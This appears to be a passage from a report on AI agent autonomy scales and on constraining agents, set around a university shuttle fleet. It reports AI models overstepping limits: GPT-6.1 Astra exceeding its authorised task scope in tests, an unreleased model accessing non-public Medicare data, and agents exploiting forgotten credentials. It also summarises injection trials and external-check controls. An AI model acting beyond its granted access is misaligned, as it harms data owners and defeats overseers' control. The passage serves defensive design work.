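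The names of levels are not standard either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng's scale with one by Morris and colleagues from 2023, which describes the AI's role. At level 2 of the Morris scale, the AI is the "consultant" and acts only when a person calls on it, whereas at level 3 of Feng's scale, the user is the "consultant" and the agent leads. A contract for a "consultant-level agent" could therefore mean either level.

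*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) bases its five levels, AL0 to AL4, on four dimensions of authority. Levels based on authority suit access rules better than levels based on ability, although each level still combines several permissions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts a company's agents into risk tiers, adopts Feng's levels and calls for stricter controls at higher ones. The tiers are a sensible way to decide which agents to examine first, provided the examination covers what each agent can access.

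### Train the model or check its actions?

Developers can also train a model to stay within its authority, so that it proposes fewer unauthorised actions. Two events in 2026 show that this remains difficult. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model went beyond the authorised scope of its tasks in internal tests (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). In June, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public Australian Medicare statistics during an evaluation, although OpenAI said that no personal health records were involved (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

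The best argument for training is that nobody can write rules for everything. If the fleet manager tells an agent to "sort out Monday", no list of permitted calls can fully define what that means. A well-trained model might avoid an absurd solution, such as cancelling every trip, even if the rules allow it. It might also consult the manager before acting, whereas a fixed check can only refuse an action once the model attempts it.

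Training an agent to stay within its permitted scope can conflict with other goals. In Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, OpenAI's head of safety systems says it is difficult to do this while still letting the agent push through obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing tasks but worse at staying within limits. A university therefore can't assume that the next version of a model will stay within the university's limits as reliably as the last one did. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, which is a good reason to repeat such tests for every version.

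Those tests can only sample the model's behaviour. In 20 of the AuthGuard-R trials, unauthorised text urged Claude Haiku 4.5 to use a tool or sensor that the mission didn't include, and the model never did. Even if those trials were typical of real use, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

An external check gives a much stronger but narrower guarantee. If its assumptions hold, no action outside the mission passes, for any model and any text. But it can't determine whether a permitted action is wise, and it has no effect on actions that don't pass through it. NIST warns that even an agent with strict limits may exploit vulnerabilities or find forgotten credentials that give it more access. The shuttle's threat model should therefore treat the language model as a possible attacker, and penetration testers should start with access to everything the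 model can reach.

The data's owner also needs a way to detect unauthorised access. An OpenAI executive agreed at the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The university can't rely on a supplier to report what the supplier's agents have done, so the university's own servers should log each agent's requests.

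For R7, the university should base its assurance case on the external check, because it can examine that program and keep it unchanged when the supplier replaces the model. It should still prefer a model that respects its authority, since a shuttle whose planner keeps proposing forbidden stops would spend much of the day waiting for new instructions. If the number of refused proposals per day jumps after an update, the fleet manager should go back to the previous model while the supplier finds out why.
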